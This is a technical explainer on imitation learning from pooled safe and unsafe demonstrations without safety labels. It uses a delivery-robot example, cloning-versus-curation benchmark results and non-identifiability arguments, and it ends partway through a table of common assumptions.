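# Imitation learning from pooled safe and unsafe demonstrations without safety labels

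## Learning from many experts when some are unsafe and none are labelled

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a behaviour from records of someone else performing it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to specify. With a few hundred hours of recorded driving, for example, nobody has to write a formula for good driving. The people or programs behind the records are usually called "experts", but Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024) prefer "teachers" in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, because whoever supplies the records need not have expert knowledge. Here, "expert" means any person or program whose recorded behaviour the learner copies, whether or not that behaviour is safe.

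*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) notes that ordinary imitation learning from fixed records assumes that the recorded behaviour is safe. This assumption fails when the records come from several experts and some of them run red lights or prescribe dangerous doses. The pooled records may also have no labels showing which experts, episodes or individual steps are safe. Without labels, learning safe behaviour requires another source of this information, usually an added assumption about the experts.

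### A delivery robot and 100 trips

Suppose a delivery robot learns from 100 recorded trips, with ten experts each steering it for ten trips. Every trip passes five junctions, and at each one the driver can take the long way round or a quicker shortcut. Seven experts always take the long way, and three always take the shortcut. Each shortcut carries an independent 10% chance of a collision, and the trip continues after a collision. The log records each junction and the way taken, but not collisions, and no trip is labelled.

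The pool therefore contains 500 decisions, 350 for the long way and 150 for the shortcut. The unsafe share, the fraction of the pool that comes from unsafe experts, is 30%. An unsafe expert averages half a collision per trip (5 × 0.1), or about 15 over the 30 unsafe trips. But the chance of taking all five shortcuts without a collision is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so about 18 of those 30 trips end without one.

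### Reward, cost and visitation

A state $s$ is the situation at one moment, here the junction where the robot stands. An action $a$ is what the driver does there. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$ records one episode, such as one trip. At each step, the reward $r(s,a)$ measures success at the task, so a faster delivery gets a higher reward. The cost $c(s,a) \ge 0$ counts safety violations. If a collision has a cost of 1, the shortcut has an average cost of 0.1 and the long way has a cost of 0.

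A Markov decision process combines states, actions and rewards with the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, on the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds the cost and a limit $b$ on it. The aim is to

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le b,$$

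where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The limit applies to an average over many episodes, so a policy can satisfy it and still cause an accident now and then. Someone also has to choose $b$. For the robot (five steps, no discounting), $b = 0.1$ would permit one shortcut per trip on average, while $b = 0$ permits none. The robot's limit here is zero.

The visitation distribution describes how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action in it:

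$$d_{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

The factor in front makes the values sum to one. Without discounting, over a trip of fixed length, the distribution is the share of decisions that fall on each state-action pair. A careful driver has 0.2 on "long way" at each of the five junctions and zero on every shortcut. Expected cost is the average of $c$ under this distribution, up to a constant factor. A policy keeps its expected cost low by rarely visiting costly state-action pairs, and with a limit of zero it has to avoid them.

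### Two ways to copy a record

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as ordinary prediction. The learner looks at a recorded state, predicts the action, and adjusts the policy to make the recorded action more probable. Over a data set $D$ of state-action pairs it solves

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[-\log \pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

The loss for a step is 0 when the recorded action has probability 1 under the policy, 0.69 when it has probability 0.5, and 4.6 when it has probability 0.01. Errors in cloning are known to compound. A small mistake can take the learner to a state that no expert visited, where its predictions are worse, and the next mistake takes it even further from the experts' states.

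Distribution matching compares whole patterns of behaviour. The learner looks for a policy whose visitation distribution $d_\pi$ is close to that of the records, $d_D$, by minimising a divergence $\mathbb{D}(d_\pi, d_D)$, which measures how far apart the two distributions are. Unlike cloning, this takes account of where the policy's own actions lead. But the learner has to know or estimate $d_\pi$, either by practising in the environment or by working out from recorded transitions where its actions would take it.

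Neither objective contains the cost $c$, so a policy that imitates the demonstrations perfectly is only as safe as they are. This is harmless when every expert is careful but a problem when three in ten are not.

### What the learner has and what it lacks

Let the experts have policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_K$. Expert $k$ is safe if the expected cost of $\pi_k$ is at most a limit $b$. The learner receives trajectories from all $K$ experts, containing only states and actions. It does not know the reward, the cost, the limit or which experts are safe, and it usually does not know how large the unsafe share is. In the strictest setting, it also cannot interact with the environment and must learn its policy from the trajectories alone.

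Success means a policy that does the task well and keeps its expected cost within the limit. A robot that never leaves the depot has no collisions, but it fails at its task. Researchers can check both criteria because they keep the rewards and costs that they hide from the learner. Burnwal and colleagues deleted all rewards and costs from their simulated trajectories before training, then compared each learned policy with one trained with access to both. They also reported the average cost of the worst 20% of runs, because an acceptable mean can hide runs with high costs. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026) used a simpler rule in *DexDICE*. They counted a policy as safe if its mean cost was within the limit, then ranked the safe policies by reward, with no credit for reducing cost further.

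How much a learner can do with the pool depends a good deal on what else the log contains. It can do the most when the log includes expert identity, a record of who produced each trajectory. The robot's log would then have a driver number from 1 to 10 beside each trip, but nothing about how that driver behaves. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) gives chess as an example: a database of games names the players but may not record their strength.

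Without driver numbers, the data do not show which ten of the 100 trips came from the same driver, or that there were ten drivers. The learner can still compare trips with each other, but it cannot combine what it learns about one trip with what it learns about the same driver's other nine.

In the remaining version, the experts are safe only some of the time. A driver might go the long way on quiet mornings and take shortcuts when late. Knowing who drove then tells us little about safety, because the same driver makes both safe and unsafe trips, or safe and unsafe turns within one trip. Seo and colleagues recorded such a case on a real robot, which a single operator drove by joystick for 114 runs, ten of them deliberately aggressive and ten deliberately conservative. If nobody had noted which runs were which, the operator's identity would not have helped to tell them apart.

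Researchers have formal models of uneven experts, but these models describe differences in skill rather than safety. Beliaev and colleagues give each expert a skill level between 0 and 1 that varies with the state, so one person can be good at washing dishes and poor at vacuuming. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats each expert's record as a mixture, with a fraction $\alpha_i$ of the steps from an optimal policy and the rest from a worse one. The learner has to estimate this fraction for each expert.

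### Where such pools come from

Pools of this kind arise because a large and varied data set needs many contributors. Beliaev and colleagues cite RoboTurk, a collection of robot demonstrations from 54 people. Companies now gather far more demonstrations. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) reports on over 200,000 hours of collection in which people operated robots through remote controls, headsets and similar interfaces. Watching that much material once at normal speed would take a hundred people a year, at 2,000 working hours each.

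Some projects pay people to review demonstrations, which supplies the labels that an unlabelled pool lacks. For *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), a data set of two-armed mobile robots, staff checked videos against twelve criteria, including unintended contact, partly because operators tire and lose concentration over long sessions. According to a passage of Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, which Greenspun (2023) quotes in *From Elon Musk, the book*, people graded video from Tesla customers' cars, and Tesla trained only on driving that received good grades.

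Even a well-kept log, such as a medical record, may not label which actions were unsafe. Patients with sepsis often receive vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Typical doses run from 0.1 to 0.2 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute, and doses above 0.75 are associated with higher mortality. In *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare*, Fang, Liu and Gong (2024) found that 2.27% of physicians' doses exceeded 0.75, and 1.71% exceeded 0.9. A program trained to imitate these physicians would have these high doses among its examples.

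Fang and colleagues argue against replacing the missing labels with a fixed cut-off such as 0.75, because the dose that endangers a patient varies from one patient to the next, and because physicians give different doses to patients whose current readings match but whose histories differ. The link with mortality is also hard to interpret, since the sickest patients probably get the most of the drug. The percentages also don't show whether a few physicians gave most of the large doses or many gave one each, and a list of names would help a learner only in the first case.

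### Unsafe is not the same as unskilled

Most research on mixed demonstrations is about differences in skill. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) describes novice operators as slower, less steady and more prone to error than practised ones. The Maniformer team found that delayed video and awkward controls cause pauses and detours in demonstrations that still succeed, and that policies trained on demonstrations with detours kept about 90% of the extra path length. Such flaws waste time, and some are also dangerous, as when a clumsy operator knocks something over, but a detour is not unsafe in itself.

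An unsafe expert can be very good at the task. The robot's three shortcut drivers arrive first on every trip, and each makes the same choice at all 50 junctions they pass. This consistency matters for methods that equate low quality with noise. In the model of Beliaev and colleagues, a low-skill expert acts partly at random, but these drivers show no randomness. Pan and colleagues define expertise as closeness to the policy with the highest reward, so if reward measures only speed, the shortcut drivers are the better experts.

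SafeMIL and DexDICE, two methods that start from a small number of labelled trajectories, use data in which both preferred and non-preferred demonstrations earn high reward. Burnwal and colleagues define the non-preferred ones, which the learner should avoid, as high-reward trajectories that break the safety limit. In their six simulated tasks, a walking, swimming or four-legged robot must move fast under a speed limit, or a simple point-shaped robot must circle, reach goals or press buttons without touching hazards.

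| Task | Reward, preferred | Reward, non-preferred | Cost, preferred | Cost, non-preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2,502 | 2,941 | 12 | 325 |
| Swimmer | 129 | 210 | 10 | 167 |
| Ant | 1,865 | 2,865 | 16 | 221 |
| Circle | 39.2 | 50.2 | 12 | 255 |
| Goal | 22.7 | 23.0 | 12 | 88 |
| Button | 27.7 | 30.1 | 12 | 174 |

The unsafe trajectories earn more reward than the safe ones in all six tasks, from 1% more in Goal to 63% more in Swimmer, at 7 to 27 times the safety cost. Part of this pattern comes from keeping only trajectories with fairly high reward, which excluded any that were both unsafe and inept. In tasks that reward speed but set a speed limit, breaking the limit also earns more reward almost by construction.

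Seo and colleagues used the same public benchmark, whose trajectories come from trained programs rather than people, but they counted unsafe trajectories of every quality. For each task, they set a reward threshold that the best 10% of safe trajectories pass. In two circling tasks, 87% and 91% of the unsafe trajectories also passed it. In one of the pushing tasks, only 7% did, compared with 10% of the safe ones. The relationship between reward and safety varies by task, so even a learner that could see the reward could not treat high reward as a sign of an unsafe expert or low reward as a sign of a safe one.

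## What plain imitation of the whole pool learns

At every junction, a clone trained on all 100 of the robot's trips takes the long way with probability 0.7 and the shortcut with probability 0.3, because 30% of the recorded choices at each junction are shortcuts. None of the ten experts mixes the two routes.

### The policy that cloning converges to

Let expert $k$ supply a fraction $w_k$ of the trajectories, and let $d_k(s)$ be the share of that expert's steps that are in state $s$. State $s$ and action $a$ then appear together in the pool with frequency $\sum_k w_k\,d_k(s)\,\pi_k(a\mid s)$.

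Cloning minimises the average of $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over these pairs. Take a junction where 70% of the recorded choices are the long way. A policy that gives the long way probability $p$ has an average loss of $-0.7\log p-0.3\log(1-p)$ there, which is lowest at $p=0.7$. In general, the best policy gives each action a probability equal to its share of the records in that state. Dividing the frequency of the pair by the frequency of the state gives

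$$\bar\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_k \beta_k(s)\,\pi_k(a\mid s),\qquad \beta_k(s)=\frac{w_k\,d_k(s)}{\sum_j w_j\,d_j(s)}.$$

The weight $\beta_k(s)$ is the fraction of the pool's visits to $s$ that expert $k$ made. At the robot's junctions it is 0.1 for every driver, because all ten pass every junction on every trip. Elsewhere it can differ greatly from an expert's share of the pool. Suppose the shortcut drivers, who supplied 30% of the trips, use a certain alley on every trip, and the careful drivers use it on one trip in five. The shortcut drivers then account for 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 68%, of the visits to the alley, so the clone mostly drives there as they do.

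Distribution matching learns the same policy if it fits the pool perfectly. Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2020), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, derive this for a pool that mixes a good policy with a worse one. They conclude that matching recovers the good policy only if all the demonstrations come from it, so their method, RIL-Co, uses a different objective.

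The paper's formula weights each policy by how often it produces the state and action together. It should weight each policy only by how often it reaches the state, because a policy equals its state-action density divided by its state density, a relation that also appears in the paper. For the robot, the paper's weights would give the long way and the shortcut a probability of 1 each. The error does not affect the paper's conclusion.

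### Expected cost stays the same, but violations spread out

The clone also visits each state as often as the pool does. Visits to a state equal the episodes that start there plus the arrivals from other states. This balance is linear, so if every expert's visitation distribution satisfies it, their weighted average does too. Only one distribution satisfies the balance under $\bar\pi$, so the clone's visitation distribution must be the pool's. With $J_c(\pi)$ for the expected total cost of an episode, it follows that

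$$J_c(\bar\pi)=\sum_k w_k\,J_c(\pi_k).$$

The clone's expected cost is the pool's average cost. For the robot, this is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 collisions per trip, above its limit of zero.

The equality assumes unlimited data, a single environment for all the experts, and a recorded state that contains everything they reacted to, plus the step number if episodes have a fixed length. It also assumes that the policy can represent a mixture, which many policies cannot. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025), for example, used networks that output one action and trained them to minimize the squared distance between that action and the recorded one. Under that loss, the best output is the mean of the recorded actions, so the clone can have a higher safety cost than any of the experts. If the long way needs a full left turn and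 the shortcut a full right turn, the mean is a 40% turn to the left, which might take the robot into the wall between them.

Even when the equality holds, the clone's violations can be distributed over episodes differently from the pool's. In the pool, 30 trips have five shortcuts each and 70 have none. The clone has no memory and chooses independently at each junction, so it avoids all five shortcuts on only 17% of trips (0.7⁵) and takes at least one on the other 83%. It still averages 1.5 shortcuts per trip, as the pool does.

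The chance of at least one collision on a trip rises from 12.3% in the pool (0.3 × (1 − 0.9⁵)) to 14.1% for the clone (1 − 0.97⁵), while the chance of two or more falls from 2.4% to 0.8%. The clone has as many collisions as the pool on average, but they are spread over more trips.

This difference grows with trip length. With 20 junctions instead of five, 26% of the pool's trips would include a collision, compared with 46% of the clone's. The pool could therefore meet a limit on the share of trips with a collision while the clone exceeds it, even though their average costs are equal.

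### Clones that remember, and clones that take the commonest action

Two common changes to the clone alter these numbers. One gives the policy the whole trip so far as input, as a language model is given all the preceding text. The other keeps the policy memoryless but always takes its most probable action instead of sampling from its action probabilities.

| | Trips with a shortcut | Collisions per trip | Trips with a collision |
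|---|---|---|---|
| The pool | 30% | 0.15 | 12.3% |
| Memoryless clone | 83% | 0.15 | 14.1% |
| History-reading clone | 30% | 0.15 | 12.3% |
| Commonest-action clone | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The history-reading clone takes the shortcut at the first junction with probability 0.3. Every recorded trip that begins with a shortcut continues with four more, so the clone also takes four more after a first shortcut. Each of its trips therefore follows one driver's style throughout, and 30% of its trips are entirely unsafe, as in the pool.

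Since the robot's first choice determines the rest, an operator who makes that choice also selects the robot's style, much as a prompt steers a language model. Early errors do more harm for the same reason. If the history-reading clone takes the first shortcut by mistake, it goes on to take all five, while the same mistake adds only one shortcut to the memoryless clone's run.

The clone that picks the most common action takes the long way everywhere and never collides. This requires no safety labels, but it only works if the safe action is the most common one in every state the robot reaches. With six shortcut drivers out of ten instead of three, the clone would take every shortcut and average 0.5 collisions per trip, compared with 0.3 for the pool, because it always copies the majority.

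Even when most drivers are careful, a clone that copies the most common action can still drive unsafely. If the seven careful drivers split over four safe routes (two, two, two and one), the shortcut is the most common choice at 30%. Some places also have no careful drivers to copy. Suppose only shortcut drivers enter a second alley, and they all speed through it. The clone normally never goes there, but if roadworks divert it into the alley, it speeds too, because every record it can draw on comes from a speeding driver.

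### When a model treats its own choices as evidence

A clone that reads the trip history in effect infers which expert it is copying. Once the clone itself takes a first shortcut, the implied probability that it is copying a shortcut driver rises from 30% to 100%. This adds no harm beyond what is already in the pool as long as a driver's identity affects only the driver's choices. The inference goes wrong when experts act on information missing from the record. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed this for sequence models, which predict each item of a record from everything before it.

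The smallest example from Ortega and colleagues has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. If it picks box 1, it then predicts a prize with certainty, because the box opened in the records always held the prize. The true chance is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

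The same problem can arise with the robot. In a modified example, the shortcuts are clear on 30% of days and risky on the rest, and all ten drivers hear by radio which it is. They take the shortcuts only on clear days, so the pool contains no collisions, but the log doesn't include the radio messages. The clone starts 30% of its trips with a shortcut, whether the day is clear or risky. It then takes four more, because in the log a first shortcut always meant a clear day. If a shortcut on a risky day has a 10% chance of a collision, the clone averages 0.105 collisions per trip (0.3 × 0.7 × 5 × 0.1), even though every expert was safe. The memoryless clone has the same average.

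In probabilistic terms, let $\theta$ be the hidden information, $a$ the model's own action and $o$ what it observes afterwards. An ordinary sequence model updates its estimate of $\theta$ as if an expert had chosen $a$:

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The model chose $a$ without knowing $\theta$, so $a$ carries no evidence about it. The correct update treats the action as an intervention, written $do(a)$, and drops the middle factor:

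$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

Ortega and colleagues compared the two updates on a gambling task with five levers. The best lever pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which lever is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. With the ordinary update, the model settled on a wrong lever in two of three runs of 20 pulls. In one of those two runs, it pulled the same wrong lever 19 times and won five times. With the intervention update, the model moved towards the best lever in all three runs.

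The bad choices persist because even a losing pull makes the model more confident in the lever it has just pulled. The pull itself counts 6 to 1 in favour of that lever being the best (0.6 against 0.1), while getting no payout counts only 3 to 1 against it (0.75 against 0.25). Three runs per method are too few to measure the effect reliably, but this arithmetic does not depend on them.

Training can remove the delusion if an expert who knows $\theta$ can provide the right next action after each of the model's own actions. A fixed pool contains no such corrections. When the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of that trajectory no longer applies, and another trajectory that begins with the model's action may come from a different $\theta$. More records of the same kind don't help. Ortega and colleagues left this case as an open problem and argued that any solution needs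 assumptions about what the hidden information could be. They also note that conditioning on past actions does little or no damage if nothing relevant is hidden or if the observations reveal it anyway.

### More data does not remove the unsafe share

The results so far describe a clone with unlimited data. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfection*, add the effect of a finite pool. Each of $N$ trajectories comes from a good policy $\pi_E$ with probability $\eta$, and otherwise from another policy $\pi_\beta$. Episodes last $H$ steps, there are $|S|$ states, and $V(\pi)$ is the expected total reward, with at most 1 per step. If the good policy always takes the same action in the same state and step, then cloning the union of all the data gives a policy $\hat\pi$ with

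$$\mathbb{E}\big[V(\pi_E)-V(\hat\pi)\big]=O\Big((1-\eta)\big(V(\pi_E)-V(\pi_\beta)\big)+\frac{|S|H^2\log N}{N}\Big),$$

where $O$ means "up to a constant factor". The part with $N$ in the denominator is sampling error, which shrinks as the pool grows. The rest is mixing error and does not depend on $N$. It is the averaging result again, since a clone of the pool earns $\eta V(\pi_E)+(1-\eta)V(\pi_\beta)$ in the limit, which falls short of $V(\pi_E)$ by exactly the mixing error.

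They also prove a matching lower bound, so a better analysis of the same method could not remove the mixing error in general. In their example, one action earns a reward of 1 per step, the others earn 0, and no action changes the state. The good expert always takes the rewarded action and the other expert never does. With enough data, the clone takes the rewarded action with probability $\eta$ and loses a fraction $1-\eta$ of the reward, and more trajectories do not reduce this loss.

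Someone who knew which trajectories were good could clone those alone. This has no mixing error, but there are only about $\eta N$ of them, so the sampling error grows to order $|S|H^2/(\eta N)$. Ignoring constants and the logarithm, the bound for the union is smaller when

$$V(\pi_E)-V(\pi_\beta)<\frac{|S|H^2}{\eta N}.$$

As a rule of thumb, adding the other policy's data helps when that policy is closer to the good one than a clone trained only on the good data would be.

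Li and colleagues saw both outcomes with four simulated running robots. On a scale from 0% for random actions to 100% for the expert, a clone of a single expert trajectory averaged 38%. Adding a million steps recorded during the expert's training raised this to 92%, because much of that material was already close to expert level. Adding ten clean trajectories and five with random actions instead gave 35%. The random trajectories made up 31% of that pool (5 of 16), and on average they more than cancelled the benefit of the ten extra clean ones. Results varied a lot between robots, though. Hopper's raw score fell from 2,468 to 558, while HalfCheetah's rose from 931 to 5,561.

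These experiments measure reward, but the theorem carries over to safety. It uses reward only as a bounded number per step that the learner never sees, and cost fits the same description. With $\varepsilon$ for the unsafe share, the clone's excess cost over the safe experts tends to

$$\varepsilon\,\big(J_c(\text{unsafe})-J_c(\text{safe})\big),$$

which is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for the robot. The bound on sampling error is of little use at the robot's scale. Even with a constant of 1 it comes to 5.8 collisions per trip, and a trip has room for only five.

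Two things do change when cost replaces reward. A small loss of reward is usually tolerable, whereas a safety limit $b$ is either met or broken. A clone of the pool meets it only if

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{b-J_c(\text{safe})}{J_c(\text{unsafe})-J_c(\text{safe})}.$$

For the robot, this allows an unsafe share of 20% at a limit of 0.1 collisions per trip and 0% at a limit of zero. Real tasks can be nearly as strict. In the table above, the walking robot's average cost was 12 in the preferred data and 325 in the non-preferred data. If the limit were 20, unsafe experts could supply at most 2.6% of its pool.

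The sign of the reward gap can also change. Li and colleagues consider extra data that earn less reward than the expert's. When unsafe experts earn more, as they do in that table, the gap is negative, so adding their trajectories raises both the clone's reward and its cost, and a developer who tracked only reward would see an improvement.

### Cloning everything compared with cloning the safe trajectories

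The most extensive measurements come from *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, in which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) built the DSRL benchmark from over 75,000 trajectories in 38 simulated tasks. For each task, they trained one clone on all the trajectories and another on only those that stayed within the cost limit. The safe-only clone is just a reference point here, because training it requires a safety label on every trajectory, which an unlabelled pool lacks.

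Normalised cost in DSRL is a policy's cost divided by the cost limit, so anything above 1 is unsafe. Normalised reward is where the policy's reward falls between the lowest and highest rewards recorded for the task. Each figure is an average over three cost limits, three training runs and 20 test episodes.

In PointCircle1, a circling task, the policy cloned from all the demonstrations had a normalised cost of 3.98 and a reward of 0.79. The policy cloned from only the safe demonstrations had a cost of 0.16 and a reward of 0.41. Using only safe data therefore cut the cost by 96% and the reward by about half. Across the three groups of tasks, the averages were as follows.

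| Tasks | Cost, all data | Cost, safe only | Reward, all data | Reward, safe only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium (21 tasks) | 3.03 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| BulletSafetyGym (8 tasks) | 3.36 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| MetaDrive driving (9 tasks) | 2.06 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.18 |

The policy cloned from the whole pool exceeded the cost limit in 31 of the 38 tasks. Its median cost was about 2.1 times the limit, with a range from 0.33 to 13.1. The policy cloned from only the safe demonstrations exceeded the limit in seven tasks and had a median cost of 0.54 times the limit, but its reward was lower in 32 tasks and higher in four. In one driving task, with a hard road and sparse traffic, using only safe data raised the cost from 1.8 to 3.25 times the limit.

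How far these numbers apply to other pools depends on the share of unsafe trajectories, which in DSRL was set by the benchmark's design. Liu and colleagues trained programs under cost limits ranging from strict to loose, merged their trajectories, and removed some with similar cost and reward to keep the pool varied. A company's log of human drivers could easily contain a much smaller or larger share of unsafe trips. The results also don't test the averaging formula directly, which would require comparing each clone's cost with the mean cost of its pool.

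Later papers often repeat the DSRL figures without rerunning the clones. Gong and colleagues report the same PointCircle1 costs with standard deviations (3.98 ± 0.55 and 0.16 ± 0.11), and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists 3.98 and 0.16. With so many random runs, agreement to two decimals almost certainly means the numbers were copied, so neither paper counts as a replication.

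Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, trained new clones on 15 of the tasks. They report raw costs, with a budget of 20 for tasks with a speed limit and 25 for the rest. The clone trained on all the demonstrations kept within budget on two tasks, and the clone trained only on safe ones did so on twelve. In PointCircle1, the first clone had a cost of 156.0 and a reward of 52.5, and the safe-only clone had a cost of 4.7 and a reward of 36.0. Undoing the normalisation in the original DSRL figure gives a raw cost of about 136 for the clone trained on everything, which roughly agrees with the 156.0 measured here.

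The two sets of results disagree on Walker2d, one of the walking robots. Gong and colleagues' clone of everything averaged 3.88 times the cost limit, while Haroon and Fleming's had a cost of 10, half the limit of 20. Gong and colleagues report a standard deviation of 3.38, so results on this task probably vary a lot between training runs. Haroon and Fleming trained their clone of everything only once per task, compared with five times for their safe-only clone, so their figure may be just as unstable.

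They also checked whether the safe-only clone does better because its data set is smaller. Clones trained on as many randomly chosen trajectories as there were safe ones went over budget on 14 of the 15 tasks. Clones trained on the trajectories with the highest reward went over on all 15. The benefit therefore comes from the safety labels, and selecting demonstrations by reward does not replace them.

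Haroon and Fleming also estimated the chance that a single episode goes over budget. Pooled over the 15 tasks, it was 63% for the clone trained on all demonstrations and 24% for the clone trained only on safe ones, even though none of the latter's training trajectories went over budget. They attribute the remaining violations to the clone's own errors and to training trajectories that were only just within budget, which leave the clone little margin.

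## Why the data alone cannot show which experts are safe

Training only on safe trips prevents many violations, but the robot's log doesn't show which trips were safe. The same 100 trips could come from a town where the shortcuts are dangerous or from one where the long way is dangerous.

### Two towns, one log

In the example so far, each shortcut carries a 10% chance of a collision and the long way carries none. The risks could be reversed, with the shortcuts following quiet lanes and the long way following a road full of lorries. If seven drivers still took the long way out of habit and three took the shortcuts, the log would be identical, but the seven would now be the unsafe experts.

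A learner turns a log into a policy, so it produces the same policy in both towns. Let $p$ be the probability that this policy takes the long way at a junction. It makes an unsafe choice with probability $1-p$ where the shortcuts are dangerous and $p$ where the long way is. The two rates add up to 1, so

$$\max(p,\,1-p)\ \ge\ \tfrac12 .$$

A learner that has to choose is therefore unsafe at least half the time in one of the towns.

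| Policy | Collisions per trip, shortcuts dangerous | Collisions per trip, long way dangerous | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of the pool | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Always the long way | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always the shortcut | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Coin toss at each junction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The coin toss has the best worst case, and it ignores the log altogether.

Recording more trips would not help, because every trip is equally probable in both towns. Data change the odds between two hypotheses only if they are more probable under one than under the other, so even a million trips would leave the odds the same. Someone who was already 90% sure, from general knowledge of towns, that the shortcuts were the dangerous option would still be 90% sure after seeing the log, and could reasonably send the robot the long way.

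Real logs often contain more than this one, such as hard braking or the collisions themselves. The two towns would then produce different logs, so the learner could distinguish them. But it would still need a cost function to identify collisions as harm, because a log full of collisions is consistent both with a town where people mind collisions and with one where they mind only late parcels.

### Inferring what the experts wanted

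A learner could instead try to infer what each driver wanted, and trust the drivers who were trying to avoid collisions. Inverse reinforcement learning does something similar by inferring a reward function from behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that behaviour alone does not determine the reward function. The paper describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $f$, which turns the reward into a policy, so that $f(R)=\pi$. For any policy and any reward, some planner satisfies this equation, such as the trivial planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

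A record of trips without collisions fits a driver who dislikes collisions and plans well. It also fits a driver who wants nothing and follows a habit, or one who wants collisions but plans so badly that none ever happens. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the last of these, because reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner adds very little to the length of the description. Empty explanations, such as the habit with no goal, are among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the empty ones.

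The bound of one half turns up here too. The regret of a policy is the reward it loses compared with the best policy for $R$. Adding a policy's regret under $R$ to its regret under $-R$ cancels the policy's own reward:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)+\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,-R)=\max_{\pi'}V_R(\pi')-\min_{\pi'}V_R(\pi').$$

The right-hand side is the regret of the worst possible policy under $R$, so $\pi$ must have at least half that regret under one of the two rewards. The calculation is the same as for $p$ and $1-p$.

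Watching people in more environments would not necessarily help, because how rational they are is also unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they reason, and that observation cannot supply them. People often agree when they judge each other's motives, and according to the paper, they can do so because they already share such assumptions.

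An unknown constraint allows still more explanations. The seven drivers might want speed but obey a ban on shortcuts, or they might be free to go anywhere and enjoy the scenery. The difference would matter if the long way closed, since drivers under a ban would wait and the others would take the shortcut. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) notes that many combinations of rewards and constraints produce the same trajectories, so its method takes the reward as given. Even with a known reward, several constraints can fit. One common remedy, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is to choose the smallest set of forbidden state-action pairs that explains the behaviour, but this choice is also an assumption that does not come from the data.

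Even if every expert were known to be safe, the demonstrations would not fully determine which other policies are safe. For this case, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that mixtures of the demonstrated policies are safe, but that any other policy is unsafe under some rewards and costs that fit all the demonstrations. If all ten drivers were certified safe, the robot could mix their routes, but it could not assume that a third route nobody had driven was safe.

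### What abstaining costs

The bound applies only to a learner that must act. Suppose the robot can abstain, by stopping or handing the decision to a person, and does so with probability $q$ at each junction. Its two unsafe rates then add up to $1-q$, so the larger one is at least $(1-q)/2$, which is zero if the robot always abstains.

To keep the unsafe rate at 5% in both towns, the robot has to abstain at 90% of junctions, or 4.5 times per trip. Abstaining doesn't improve the decisions it still makes, half of which are unsafe. In the driving experiments of Lindner and colleagues, the program sometimes found no policy within its safe set and fell back on a controller that stood still before the intersection, which broke no rules but earned a return of zero.

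The robot can abstain much less often if the experts disagree only occasionally. If each trip also had 45 routine decisions on which all ten drivers agreed, the robot could act on those and call for help only at the five junctions, or for 10% of decisions. This assumes that the shared behaviour is safe, which is wrong if all ten drivers have the same bad habit.

Stopping must also be safe. A robot that halts on a level crossing is in danger, and so is a patient with very low blood pressure whose treatment program gives no dose recommendation.

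### Assumptions that break the tie

To do better, the learner needs information from outside the pool. Five assumptions are common.

| Assumption | What it adds | How to check it | A case where it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most demonstrations are safe | The commoner behaviour is probably the safe one | Review a random sample of trips | Most drivers speed on an empty road |
| Each expert is consistent | A verdict on one trip covers the driver's other trips | Compare each driver's trips at different times of day | A driver takes shortcuts only when late |
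| Safe experts overlap in what they do | Behaviour that several experts share is more likely to be safe | Count how often experts choose the same action in the same state | Careful drivers use four different routes, while the fast ones share one |
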